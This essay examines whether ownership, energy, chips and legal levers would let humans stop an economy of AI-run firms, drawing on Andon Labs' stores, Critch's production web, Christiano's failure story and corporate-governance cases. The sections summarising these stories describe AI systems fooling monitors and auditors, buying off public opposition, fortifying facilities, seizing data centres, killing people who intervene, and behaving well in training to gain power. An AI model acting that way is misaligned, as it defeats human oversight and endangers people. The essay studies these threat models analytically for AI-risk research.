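# Whether ownership, energy, chips and seizure would let humans stop an economy of AI-run firms

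## What it would mean to stop an economy run by AI firms

An AI-run firm is a company whose decisions, from purchasing to strategy, come mostly from AI systems, whoever owns it on paper. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry that such firms could one day make up much of the economy and slip out of human control. A common reply is that humans could shut the firms down because they own the firms, the land they stand on, the power plants that supply them and the chips they run on. That reply is right for the AI-run firms that journalists had documented by late 2026. It is much less clear whether it would hold for thousands of such firms trading with each other, because it relies on several unstated assumptions, some of which depend on scale.

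A lever is something humans hold that AI-run firms need or must obey, and that its holders could withhold or enforce to stop those firms. Examples are a power connection, a supply of chips, a court order and a majority of the shares. Title is legal ownership as courts record and enforce it. A person can hold title to a company without directing it, as when someone owns every share of a firm in which an AI system makes nearly every decision.

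### AI-run firms in 2026

The best-documented example of an AI-run firm is a small shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and turn a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

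Humans still control Luna's shop. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary, formally employs the workers, and runs a monitoring program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab's staff, who can step in over a chat channel. They did so in the summer of 2026, before the dismissal of a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, which the press reported as the first firing by an AI boss. According to the logs, a lab employee had to prompt Luna to look up attendance rules that it had written and then lost track of. Luna recommended a formal warning. The employee then listed the worker's failings and asked Luna to think about whether the job was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this question, which the lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson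 conceded was a leading one, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), citing TIME. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The shop is doing badly as a business, and after five months its $100,000 had shrunk to $61,186. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at roughly $20,000 and the bill for the AI itself at about the same. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist", as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Mona's tasks include ordering, finances, supplier contracts, hiring and the paperwork for food licences, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Willison (2026) relays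 that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove.

These firms are AI-run in the sense that an AI system makes most of the decisions, but they still depend heavily on people. Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", and Fortune (2026) notes that humans still do the physical work. The founders want to go further. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent it says is designed to run any company with full autonomy. In Business Today's summary, the founders think keeping humans in the loop will not remain workable at scale. They are selling the product, and their own shop's accounts are a reason to doubt that the change is close. The switch-off argument matters most if the founders turn out to be right.

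### Multipolar failure and the production web

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many competing AI systems, firms or states produce together, with no single one in charge. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes the version most relevant to companies. In it, a "production web" of automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing until they need nothing from outside. The web forms without a plan, because companies that automate their decisions outcompete those that don't. It goes on producing in ways that eventually harm people, who by then cannot stop it. Critch presents this as a set of stories, not a forecast, but he draws from them the general claim that shutting down "this or that AI system or company" would not be enough, which contradicts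 the switch-off argument. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up.

### The premises

The claim that humans could always switch the firms off has six premises.

1. Humans hold title to something the firms need, or have physical access to it.
2. Humans can tell when to act, and on what.
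3. Someone has the authority to act, and the people who must carry out the order obey.
4. The act stops the whole harmful process and not just one firm within it.
5. The cost of acting is bearable.
6. The firms cannot prevent it.

The one-sentence reply mentions only ownership and access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study that does not estimate probabilities, gives more of the conditions for stopping AI in what it calls the shutdown assumption: people identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The paper accepts that these conditions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures for intervening. The assumption does not separately mention resistance by the firms, which could mean a lawsuit, a move to another country, a campaign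 to win over voters or, in the more extreme stories, armed defence. Resistance deserves its own premise because it can defeat an act that would have worked on a passive target.

The premises also have to be true of the same lever at the same time. Suppose that cutting electricity would reach every firm but do more damage than anyone could bear, while withholding new chips would do little damage but take years to have an effect. Each premise is then true of some lever, but no lever would stop the firms in time without unbearable damage. The argument's defenders would need one lever that passes every test, or a combination in which each lever makes up for another's weakness (for example, withholding chips now to slow the firms' growth while the courts work).

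Timing is also a problem, because evidence that a group of firms does harm tends to build up as the firms grow and everyone comes to rely on them more. By the time a society has a compelling reason to stop them, doing so could be enormously disruptive, even if it would have been easy years earlier. Even at Andon Market, where the owner can read the logs, a worker was repeatedly late for months before anyone prompted the agent to deal with it. The lab may have been waiting on purpose to see what Luna would do, but either way, access to the records did not by itself lead to a decision.

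### Where the argument plainly works

Imagine a company that stores and ships kitchenware from one rented warehouse. Robots fetch the goods. An AI system on rented servers buys the stock, sets prices, negotiates with carriers and decides whether to open a second site. Three technicians repair the robots, and one woman owns all the shares. She learns that the system has kept selling a recalled pan, and she decides to close the company.

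The owner holds title to the business, and her technicians have the keys. She knows what to stop and where it is. Nobody disputes her right to shut the business. She pays the technicians, and they cut the power when she asks. She cancels the server account and tells the bank to block payments. Her customers buy their pans from another shop that afternoon. The only losses are some unsold stock and three jobs. The AI system might send her a persuasive email, or have a lawyer send one, but that would not keep the robots running. All six premises hold, and she can stop the business within a day.

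Closing the warehouse is easy mostly because of conditions outside it. Customers can shop elsewhere, and the technicians can look for other work. The bank, the server company and the courts all take their instructions from people. Andon Labs could close its San Francisco store just as easily, for much the same reasons. The ease of closing one warehouse is therefore good evidence about a single AI-run firm among human institutions, but weak evidence about a world in which the other shops, the bank and the server company are also AI-run firms.

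### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component, such as a model, a server or a company, and stopping the process it takes part in. A process is what several components do together, and it can continue when one of them stops. In the warehouse example, the component is the company and the process is the sale of dangerous pans. If two other AI-run shops stock the same pan, closing the first moves the sales to them.

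The process can outlast the component in at least two ways. First, another component can replace it. Critch explains replacement by treating competitive pressure as a control loop. When a firm drops out, the demand it served remains, and the pressure favours whichever firm can meet that demand fastest and most cheaply. Second, people and machines have already acted on the component's output. If the owner closes the warehouse today, a lorry carrying yesterday's order still arrives tomorrow, and the pans already sold stay in people's kitchens. Shutting down the source prevents further harm of that kind but does not undo the harm already under way.

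A small case from October 2026, in which AI played no reported part, shows that one component of a business can close while the process it served continues. Blur runs a marketplace for NFTs, which are digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain. According to The Block's *Blur to shut down frontend next month as NFT trading volume dwindles* (2026), the company announced that it would close its website but keep the marketplace protocol, the underlying software that handles the trading, in operation. Blur chose to leave the protocol running, so this was not a failed attempt to stop it, and the company did set a date for its lending service to stop matching new loans. The market had already shrunk because customers left, with monthly trading falling from about $1.43 billion in March 2023 to under $7 million three years later.

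None of this makes a network of firms impossible to control, since barriers between systems, shutdown procedures agreed in advance and coordinated authority can all preserve the power to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim otherwise, but they argue that such measures have to be tested against the whole process, including whatever can continue after individual components stop running.

### Three different aims

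"We could stop them" can mean three things, and proof that one is possible is not proof of the others.

The warehouse owner stopped one firm. That is the right aim when the fault lies in that firm, such as a fraud or a badly configured system, and it causes little disruption because the rest of the economy fills the gap.

Halting a sector such as warehousing would mean closing every AI-run warehouse in a country. Each owner can close only her own warehouses, and if she does so voluntarily, she loses customers to those who stay open. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer a general halt. Someone with authority over the whole sector, usually a government, has to decide which warehouses count as AI-run and close them at roughly the same time. Foreign warehouses may still ship across the border. Shops that depend on the closed warehouses begin to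 run short because rivals can no longer fill the gap.

Stopping the economy while keeping people fed is a different kind of task. Cutting all electricity would stop AI-run firms, but it would also stop water pumps, cold stores and hospitals. The hard part is stopping the firms selectively, or having enough human-run capacity ready to take over food, water, power, medicine and payments before the firms go down. This kind of stop is the one that matters for the production web. In one of Critch's versions, governments want a shutdown but find no way to get one without civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. Being able to close a shop, or even every shop of one kind, doesn't show that governments could avoid that outcome.

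### Five questions to ask of any lever

The premises turn into questions that can be put to each lever separately.

- Who can use it? This covers who holds the lever, whether they have the authority to use it, and whether the people who must carry out the order will obey.
- On what target? A lever may act on one firm, on a sector or on everything connected to a grid, and its holder has to know which of these the danger calls for.
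- What keeps running afterwards? This is the difference between a component and a process.
- How fast does it work? A slow lever demands early warning, and it gives the firms time to find a way round.
- What does it cost the people who depend on the firms?

Resistance isn't a separate question because it can change the answers to all five. A firm might win over the person who controls the lever, disguise which assets belong to it, move its work elsewhere, delay, or make itself so useful that stopping it would do more harm. These tactics overlap with six factors that Sienicki and Sienicki say determine the capacity to intervene: the ability to locate, observe and isolate the process, the availability of effective authority, the dependence of important functions on the system, and independent fallback capacity. They write that capacity as a function of the six factors without specifying the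 function, and say it is not a calibrated index. The five questions don't produce a score either, but they make it harder to count a lever as strong just because it does well on one of them.

Cutting off Luna's AI is a simple test case. Anthropic could close Andon Labs's account, or Andon Labs could stop paying, and either step would cut off only one customer. The lease, the stock and the clerks' guaranteed wages would all continue. Customers make their purchases through the agent, so the checkout would stop until someone set up an ordinary card reader. The cutoff would probably take effect as soon as somebody disabled the account, although the lab might then move the shop to another company's model. After the firing, it replayed the same scenario on seven frontier models, as News Anyway reports. Hardly anyone would suffer. Anthropic could also cut off all its customers on the same day, perhaps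 just as quickly, but that would affect every business that had built its work on those models. Nobody has measured how much damage that would do, and firms using a competitor's models would carry on as before.

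## When the failure stories say the levers are lost

Andon Labs can close its shop because nearly everything around the shop still takes instructions from people. The best-known stories of multipolar failure describe how that could change. Each story includes a period when people could stop the firms and explains why it ends, sometimes at length and sometimes in half a sentence.

Critch tells the production web story in four versions, numbered 1a to 1d. A week after he posted it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about a society that monitors its machines carefully and loses control of them anyway. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, anticipated both stories, and Critch credits it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a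 related case as an argument rather than a story. Only version 1d gives dates, so the other stories show only the order in which losses happen.

### Land and power join the web early

Version 1a begins with software that advises managers. It reads a company's cash flows and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and proves able to direct the staff by itself. Automated firms then begin trading with each other, and Critch first names those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. "Precision manufacturing" firms grow alongside them, with robots that can build almost anything if they have materials, a place to build, some 3D printers and electricity. The first group sells most of what the second needs, so the web of firms can do without outside suppliers.

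So the web includes land and power before most of the human workers have left. Software and robots replace the workers over the next few years, and the firms stop using human currencies after that. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, but the levers are lost in the same order.

At this stage people have lost one lever, because outside suppliers can no longer stop the web by refusing to sell it steel or electricity. But the firms still have human board members, who appear later in the story, worried and overwhelmed. A power station inside the web is still in a country with a government and a police force. A regulator can order a utility to disconnect a customer even if software makes all the utility's decisions, as long as somebody can enforce the order. Critch doesn't say when enforcement stops working. The first sign that it has is a phrase near the end about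 how well the firms have defended their facilities.

In this part of the story, Critch doesn't say whether the "almost anything" that the robots can build includes advanced chips, or where the web gets its computing if it doesn't. The automated organisations buy computing from human companies only in version 1d, during their first weeks of business, and none of those companies refuses to sell, although they could have.

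### Payments, courts and a request for a shutdown

The next lever lost is control over money. In version 1a, the firms strike deals faster than banks can handle, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators then lose the paper trail and learn little from auditing the companies. Losing sight of payments also makes them hard for a government to freeze.

Critch wrote version 1c partly to show that it wouldn't help if banks sped up. Some banks automate themselves, and the web's firms move their accounts to those banks. Regulators demand more regular and detailed reports on what the firms spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too, or "fall behind in significance". In this version, regulators may well have the records they need, but they lose the willingness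 to act on them. Critch comments that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, only that they eventually do.

Courts fail for the same reason in every slow version. The web sells people a wealth of cheap goods, and the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard, so it is "difficult or impossible" to make a case for liability or harm. Under that standard, American antitrust law judges a company's conduct mainly by whether it hurts consumers, for instance by raising prices. This explains well why an antitrust case would fail, but not why a farmer whose well ran dry couldn't sue the factory next door, since pollution, contract and injury claims don't depend on the price of consumer goods.

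In version 1c, some people ask officials to shut the web down while others are still unsure whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Governments see no way to carry out the shutdown without civil war. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected to this step in the comments, arguing that a few powerful states would have the means and the motive to force a shutdown.

In all the slow versions, everyone agrees on the danger only after the web's facilities have become "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs", by which point humans can't stop them. The stories end when arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, run down.

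### Free houses and fortified factories

Version 1d tells a similar story that takes little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and gives away software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules and payments run as programs on a blockchain. These DAOs can also negotiate in ordinary language. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, partly because some DAOs use anonymous news sites to leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them.

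Most people don't notice. The ones who do are well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers, who are also best placed to act. But before anyone can coordinate a response, several DAOs have arranged for mining companies, builders and robot makers to supply large, well-defended facilities, and construction starts within six months.

The DAOs acquire land later than in version 1a, and by an ordinary purchase. Between months six and twelve, one DAO that has done well on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. It builds free solar-powered homes and robotic farms, and by month twelve it is finishing 100,000 houses a day. Many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or second houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". Governments worry, but Critch notes that they respond more slowly and with less coordination than they would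 to a pandemic, because the DAOs look beneficial.

In the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit leaders who hesitate. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case the others attack. Humans who later want to stop the factories face defences that the DAOs built largely against each other. This is the only version in which Critch explains where the defences come from.

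### A halt that stays possible

Christiano's story starts with a similar boom. Machine learning runs factories and shipping, picks investments and designs new machines. New chip plants are built faster than ever before. People soon can't tell a good factory design from a bad one by looking at it, so they judge by results, such as whether the products sell and the money comes in. When a system cheats, they correct the measure it was trained on.

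Even when automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, people still understand things "well enough that we could shut the whole thing down". They could scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that stopped alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can give it good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Meanwhile people are getting beautiful new homes and can't clearly see the harm.

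In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the government could apparently enforce a halt but holds back because of a foreign rival, whereas in version 1c a shutdown means war at home. The rival is no longer a reason to hold back if both countries halt together. States later sign treaties against the worst offences, and the treaties seem to work, at least in the sense that nobody is dying. Christiano doesn't say whether anyone proposed a treaty for a joint halt or, if so, why it failed.

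In his story, people gradually lose the ability to tell whether they need a halt, and he never names a moment when the halt becomes impossible. At first, watchdog systems can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later a watchdog can produce a frightening story about anything, and people stop listening. Some AI auditors report that all is well, while those trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of robots and components that make no sense to them. They can trace a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. Only another AI system can tell them whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, and that system was trained to make sure nothing ever causes trouble.

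Force comes at the very end. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill the humans who try to intervene.

Christiano thinks alignment will probably be easier than in his story, society less competent and the outcome better, and he puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story takes roughly three years to go from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one, which he finds a bit fast. He calls a much slower version significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He also sketches a variant in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power for some goal of its own. That system would only have to make sure that people couldn't take back the resources it controls, without needing to deceive every sensor, and he thinks the failure would usually come somewhat earlier.

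### Humans keep the shares and lose influence

In Alexander's essay, humans lose almost everything except legal title. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs businesses, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and the company's customers become the trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could grow for centuries without serving anybody.

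Alexander then asks who would own it, and his answer favours the people who trust in ownership. Humans have to invest in the first company, so even if companies own companies that own companies, humans should remain "the stockholders of last resort", though he adds "is this right?" in brackets. He thinks humans would drop out only by accident. For example, a steel company that wants only mining robots and a robot company that wants only steel could keep trading with each other even if nobody else wanted either product. Or a hundred layers of companies could separate a mine from its human owners, with each layer slightly misreading what the one above it wants.

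Alexander is much gloomier about regulation. Suppose a government bans Uber. Somebody could write a replacement app that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a small bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thinks it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the company. But a city that fined a few hundred drivers, whose cars are in plain view, could make the app useless to most people even if it didn't destroy it.

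Kulveit and colleagues start from how much the economy currently depends on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can therefore put pressure on companies by striking, boycotting or refusing to work in an industry. Companies also serve human wants without that pressure, because humans do the work and spend the wages. As AI takes over the work, both effects weaken.

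The researchers distinguish two degrees of loss. In the milder one, humans stay rich through shares, redistribution or a basic income, and GDP rises, but they direct less and less of the economy. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford. Early warning may be poor, since wages in the paper's simplified model rise during the first phase of automation and collapse before automation is complete.

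The paper argues that taxing the AI firms and handing out the money would move the problem to the state. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil-rich governments today. If AI systems also staff the police and the army, the state no longer needs people who could refuse its orders, such as soldiers told to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces could shut firms down without worrying that its officers would disobey, but citizens asking for a shutdown would have less influence over it.

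### The reasons, sorted

Humans lose a lever in these stories for six kinds of reason. *Self-sufficiency* means the firms no longer need what humans could withhold. *Incomprehension* means people can't tell what to stop or when. *Dependence* means people need the firms, or like what they provide, too much to act. *Defence* means the firms can resist or evade enforcement. *Rivalry* means whoever acts first loses to somebody who doesn't. *Purchase* means the firms buy the lever from whoever holds it.

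| Story | Lever | When humans lose it | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 1a and 1b | Refusing to supply land, power or materials | Early, before most workers leave | Automated firms in these sectors supply each other | Self-sufficiency |
| Critch, 1a | Bank records and account freezes | After the workers leave | Banks are too slow, so firms use digital currencies | Self-sufficiency, incomprehension |
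| Critch, 1c | Strict regulation | As countries with looser rules boom | Strict countries relax or fall behind | Rivalry |
| Critch, 1a to 1c | Lawsuits | Before people agree on the danger | Cheap goods leave no harm to show in court | None of the six |
| Critch, 1c | Government shutdown | When some people ask for one | It would mean civil war | Dependence, defence |
| Critch, 1d | Control of land | Months six to twelve | A DAO buys control of real estate firms | Purchase |
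| Critch, 1d | Public opposition | Months six to twelve | Free homes, food and gifts | Dependence |
| Critch, all versions | Physical force | By the time everyone agrees on the danger | Facilities are everywhere, defended and essential | Defence, dependence |
| Christiano | A national halt | No fixed moment | Military irrelevance unless China halts too | Rivalry |
| Christiano | Inspection | Later, as the machines outpace human understanding | Nobody can tell what a factory makes | Incomprehension |
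| Christiano | Entering the data centres | At the end | Machines seize them and stop or kill those who intervene | Defence |
| Alexander | Regulation | Once firms run on scattered computers | No head office or border holds them | Defence |
| Alexander | Shares | Never, except by accident | Investment traces back to humans | Not lost |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Strikes and consumer spending | As AI replaces human work | Firms need fewer workers, and workers lose income | Self-sufficiency |
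| Kulveit and colleagues | Land and energy | In the severe version | AI systems outbid humans | Purchase |

In these stories, by the time firms can hold off the police or an army, people have already failed to act for some other reason. The exception is version 1d, where the DAOs start work on their defended facilities within six months. For a long time in the slower stories, a determined government could physically win, but it doesn't try because it is confused, comfortable or afraid of a rival. An argument only about who controls the power station leaves out most of that period.

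### The levers that somebody pulls

The switch-off argument relies heavily on levers, but the characters in these stories rarely pull one. Christiano includes the most attempts, and several succeed. Regulators shut down a fraudulent investment fund, although its customers still lose a lot of money. When a factory colludes with its auditors to inflate a quarterly report, people correct the figures and train the systems with heavy penalties for audits that later prove false. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced, new rules and a great many cameras make someone answerable for each attack, and cities become safe again. Those measures work on harms that people can see. Nobody stops the people who dismantle the incomprehensible factory either, but they learn nothing they could act on.

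In Critch's versions, regulators demand reports and some citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments conclude that a shutdown would mean civil war. Nobody cuts the power to a single factory as a test, stops the web of firms one region at a time, or builds up human-run farms and power stations before closing the firms. In Alexander's example, the government bans a company and a replacement appears, but this is a thought experiment of a few sentences.

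None of these stories shows a government seriously trying to withhold electricity or chips, or shareholders voting to close a firm, and follows the attempt until it fails. The closest is Christiano's single sentence about the humans who try to intervene at the end. The stories may still be right about what would happen, but they don't show how a shutdown would fail.

### What the writers argue and what they assert

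The first loss, and the best supported, is the move of decisions from people to software. Critch, Alexander, and Kulveit and colleagues all explain it the same way: companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. One reviewer on the forum where Critch posted called the post among the most important written on AI doom scenarios, but found its efficiency assumption unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate everything. Both would slow the process, giving people more of the time they need to use the levers.

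The most careful argument in these stories is Christiano's case that people would stop understanding what is happening. He describes how each monitoring method works at first, why people come to rely on it, and how it then stops being informative. He also gives reasons for his claim that rivalry would prevent a halt, but they leave open the possibility of a joint treaty, which his own story raises.

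Critch describes dependence concretely in version 1d, where he shows who receives the houses and why they keep quiet. In the slower versions he gives it only a clause. It is plausible that people would be "depending on them to survive" in an economy where automated firms grow most of the food, but he doesn't describe how human farms closed or whether anybody kept a reserve. He says even less about defence. Outside version 1d, he doesn't explain how a manufacturing company came to have fortifications or why the state allowed it. Christiano at least describes how a private force could arise. In his story, automated contractors build the army, automated systems choose its weapons, and AI systems also run the checks that would catch somebody raising such a force.

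Critch could fairly answer that if one version of his story has a flaw, competitive pressure will lead to the same outcome by another route. That is a reasonable argument about markets, where one firm can exploit another's mistake. It is less convincing about governments, because a state that keeps the ability to shut off power would have to fail to use it every time, in every version, for his claim to hold. Critch doesn't treat that failure as inevitable. He says he thinks the problems in his stories are tractable, and he suggests reducing competitive pressure to a more tolerable level, which would mean acting long before any shutdown.

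The claim that humans would lose ownership is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues write that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", citing Alexander's essay. The essay describes companies "controlled by nobody but themselves" as the end goal of automating corporate governance. But when Alexander considers who would hold the shares, he concludes that they should trace back to humans, barring an accident. In Critch's story, human board members also keep their seats, at least until late in the story. Christiano, commenting on Critch's post, disputed that well-designed firms would stop serving their shareholders at all.

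## Shareholders and boards of AI-run firms

Whether Christiano is right depends partly on what shareholders can do to a firm that stops serving them. The law gives them a great deal of power, but they mostly exercise it through other people.

### What a shareholder can do

In Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year. The board of directors has legal authority over everything the company does, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A shareholder who wants the chief executive dismissed has to persuade the board to do it, or persuade other shareholders to elect a different board. A majority can usually remove directors early, but at many big companies shareholders can't call a meeting themselves, so they have to wait for the next annual one. Delaware also requires every director to be a human being,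 so although an AI system can do all of a chief executive's work, it can't legally sit on the board that supervises that work.

Directors who want to merge the company, sell nearly all its assets or dissolve it generally need the shareholders' approval. Shareholders can't normally start any of these themselves, but they can dissolve the company without the directors if every shareholder signs a written consent. This exception matters for small firms. The owner of the kitchenware warehouse could use it in an afternoon, because she is the only shareholder. The company would still exist for three years to pay its debts and answer lawsuits, but it couldn't carry on its business.

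Outsiders sometimes win board seats at large companies. In December 2020 a small investment fund called Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, began a campaign against the oil company's strategy. About six months later, three of its candidates had won seats on the twelve-member board because some of the largest fund managers voted for them. The fund couldn't have done this at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's special class of shares gives him most of the votes although he owns less than a fifth of the company.

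### Rights in reserve and control from day to day

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, defined ownership as residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how to use an asset wherever no contract or law already settles the matter. These rights matter because no contract covers every case. The warehouse owner's agreement with the supplier of her AI manager, for example, may not mention whether the manager can lend her robots to a rival during a strike. If it doesn't, she decides, because she owns the robots.

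Hart and Moore stress that the owner of an asset, such as a warehouse, can keep other people away from it. A manager who is productive only inside the warehouse therefore has a good reason to please the owner. But the owner's power also depends on how easily she can find another manager. If nobody else can run the warehouse, locking the manager out hurts the owner too.

AI managers change this calculation because a company can own the files that make up an AI system, whereas a human executive's skills leave with the executive. A firm that owns its managing system outright can switch it off, copy it or restore an earlier version, so the theory predicts that its shareholders would have more power over management than shareholders have today. A firm that rents the system, as Luna's shop rents Claude, has none of these rights, which belong to the AI developer. And if the firm's robots, contracts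 and software all depend on one irreplaceable system, the shareholders keep their legal rights but can't switch the system off without stopping the firm's operations.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had taken a gloomier view of shareholders' power in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and classed 44% of them as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough shares to control the company. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held less than 1%. A shareholder with such a small stake gains little by studying the accounts, and the managers decide what goes on the ballot. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control.

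On their analysis, the gap would widen if managers were AI systems that work faster than any board. A board that meets every two months can't keep track of a firm that renegotiates thousands of contracts a day, and it sees mostly what management chooses to report. The AI researcher Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that investors today can do little more than prevent management's worst abuses. He expects human oversight to become nominal with AI managers who know more, move faster and coordinate better.

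These predictions are compatible. Whoever holds the residual control rights should win an open fight for control of a firm, and Berle and Means explain why owners rarely start one.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had an unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a fast-growing business and answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but had no vote.

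The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back in five days. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned as president. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to rehire Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal, said he regretted his part in it. Two of the others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when Altman returned, according to CBS News.

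Testimony in 2026 showed how long OpenAI's board had taken to act and how little it had known. The testimony was given in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for around a year before the board fired Altman, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Toner testified that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and hadn't been surprised, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Former directors and executives described Altman as resisting the board's oversight. He blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive anyone, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

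The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and going through more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that the firm found the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also concluded that the directors hadn't realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company, according to Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. The two directors who oversaw the review, named by OpenAI (2023) as Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and the company published only a summary. This is a reason for caution about the verdict on Altman, though the finding that the old board had acted within its powers didn't favour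 the people who commissioned the review.

The board had the authority and used it, but backed down because of the damage that holding out would have done. Hart and Moore's theory explains the outcome well. The board controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and models, but those were worth much less without the people who worked on them, and Microsoft was ready to hire those people. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. They could have held out and let the staff leave, but they settled.

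In a firm run by AI systems that it owns, the board could replace the chief executive without losing the staff, because software can't resign and go to Microsoft. In that respect, the OpenAI case makes a board's power to replace the chief executive look weaker than it would be. But customers, lenders and suppliers could still threaten to leave, and a board that learned about ChatGPT from Twitter would presumably know even less about a company run at machine speed. The case also didn't test the power of shareholders, because OpenAI's main investors wanted Altman back in November 2023 and sided with him against the board that was meant to restrain him. Investors and directors can therefore disagree, which the claim that "humans own the firms" leaves out.

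### Software that advises on the vote

Most people who own shares through a pension or an index fund never vote them. The fund manager votes on their behalf, or by proxy, at thousands of company meetings a year. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have long sold fund managers advice on how to vote. In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase told its staff that it was dropping such advisers for American companies and would use an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, instead. The tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommends how to vote. The bank's portfolio managers still make the decisions, but a manager with hundreds of recommendations to get through in the spring may not overturn many.

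Software could help owners monitor management. Berle and Means's small shareholder stays uninformed because reading the accounts takes more effort than it is worth to her, and software removes nearly all of that effort. A fund with stakes in 3,000 companies could check every filing for signs that management had stopped keeping the board informed.

The AI systems that help funds vote could also weaken shareholder votes as a check on management. In an AI-run firm, a management system would draft the filings that the fund's system reads, and it could learn which wording tends to win approval. If several large funds relied on the same underlying model, a firm that found a weakness in it could exploit that weakness with all of them. Proxy IQ is too new for its record to show which effect is larger.

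### Boards that stop checking in

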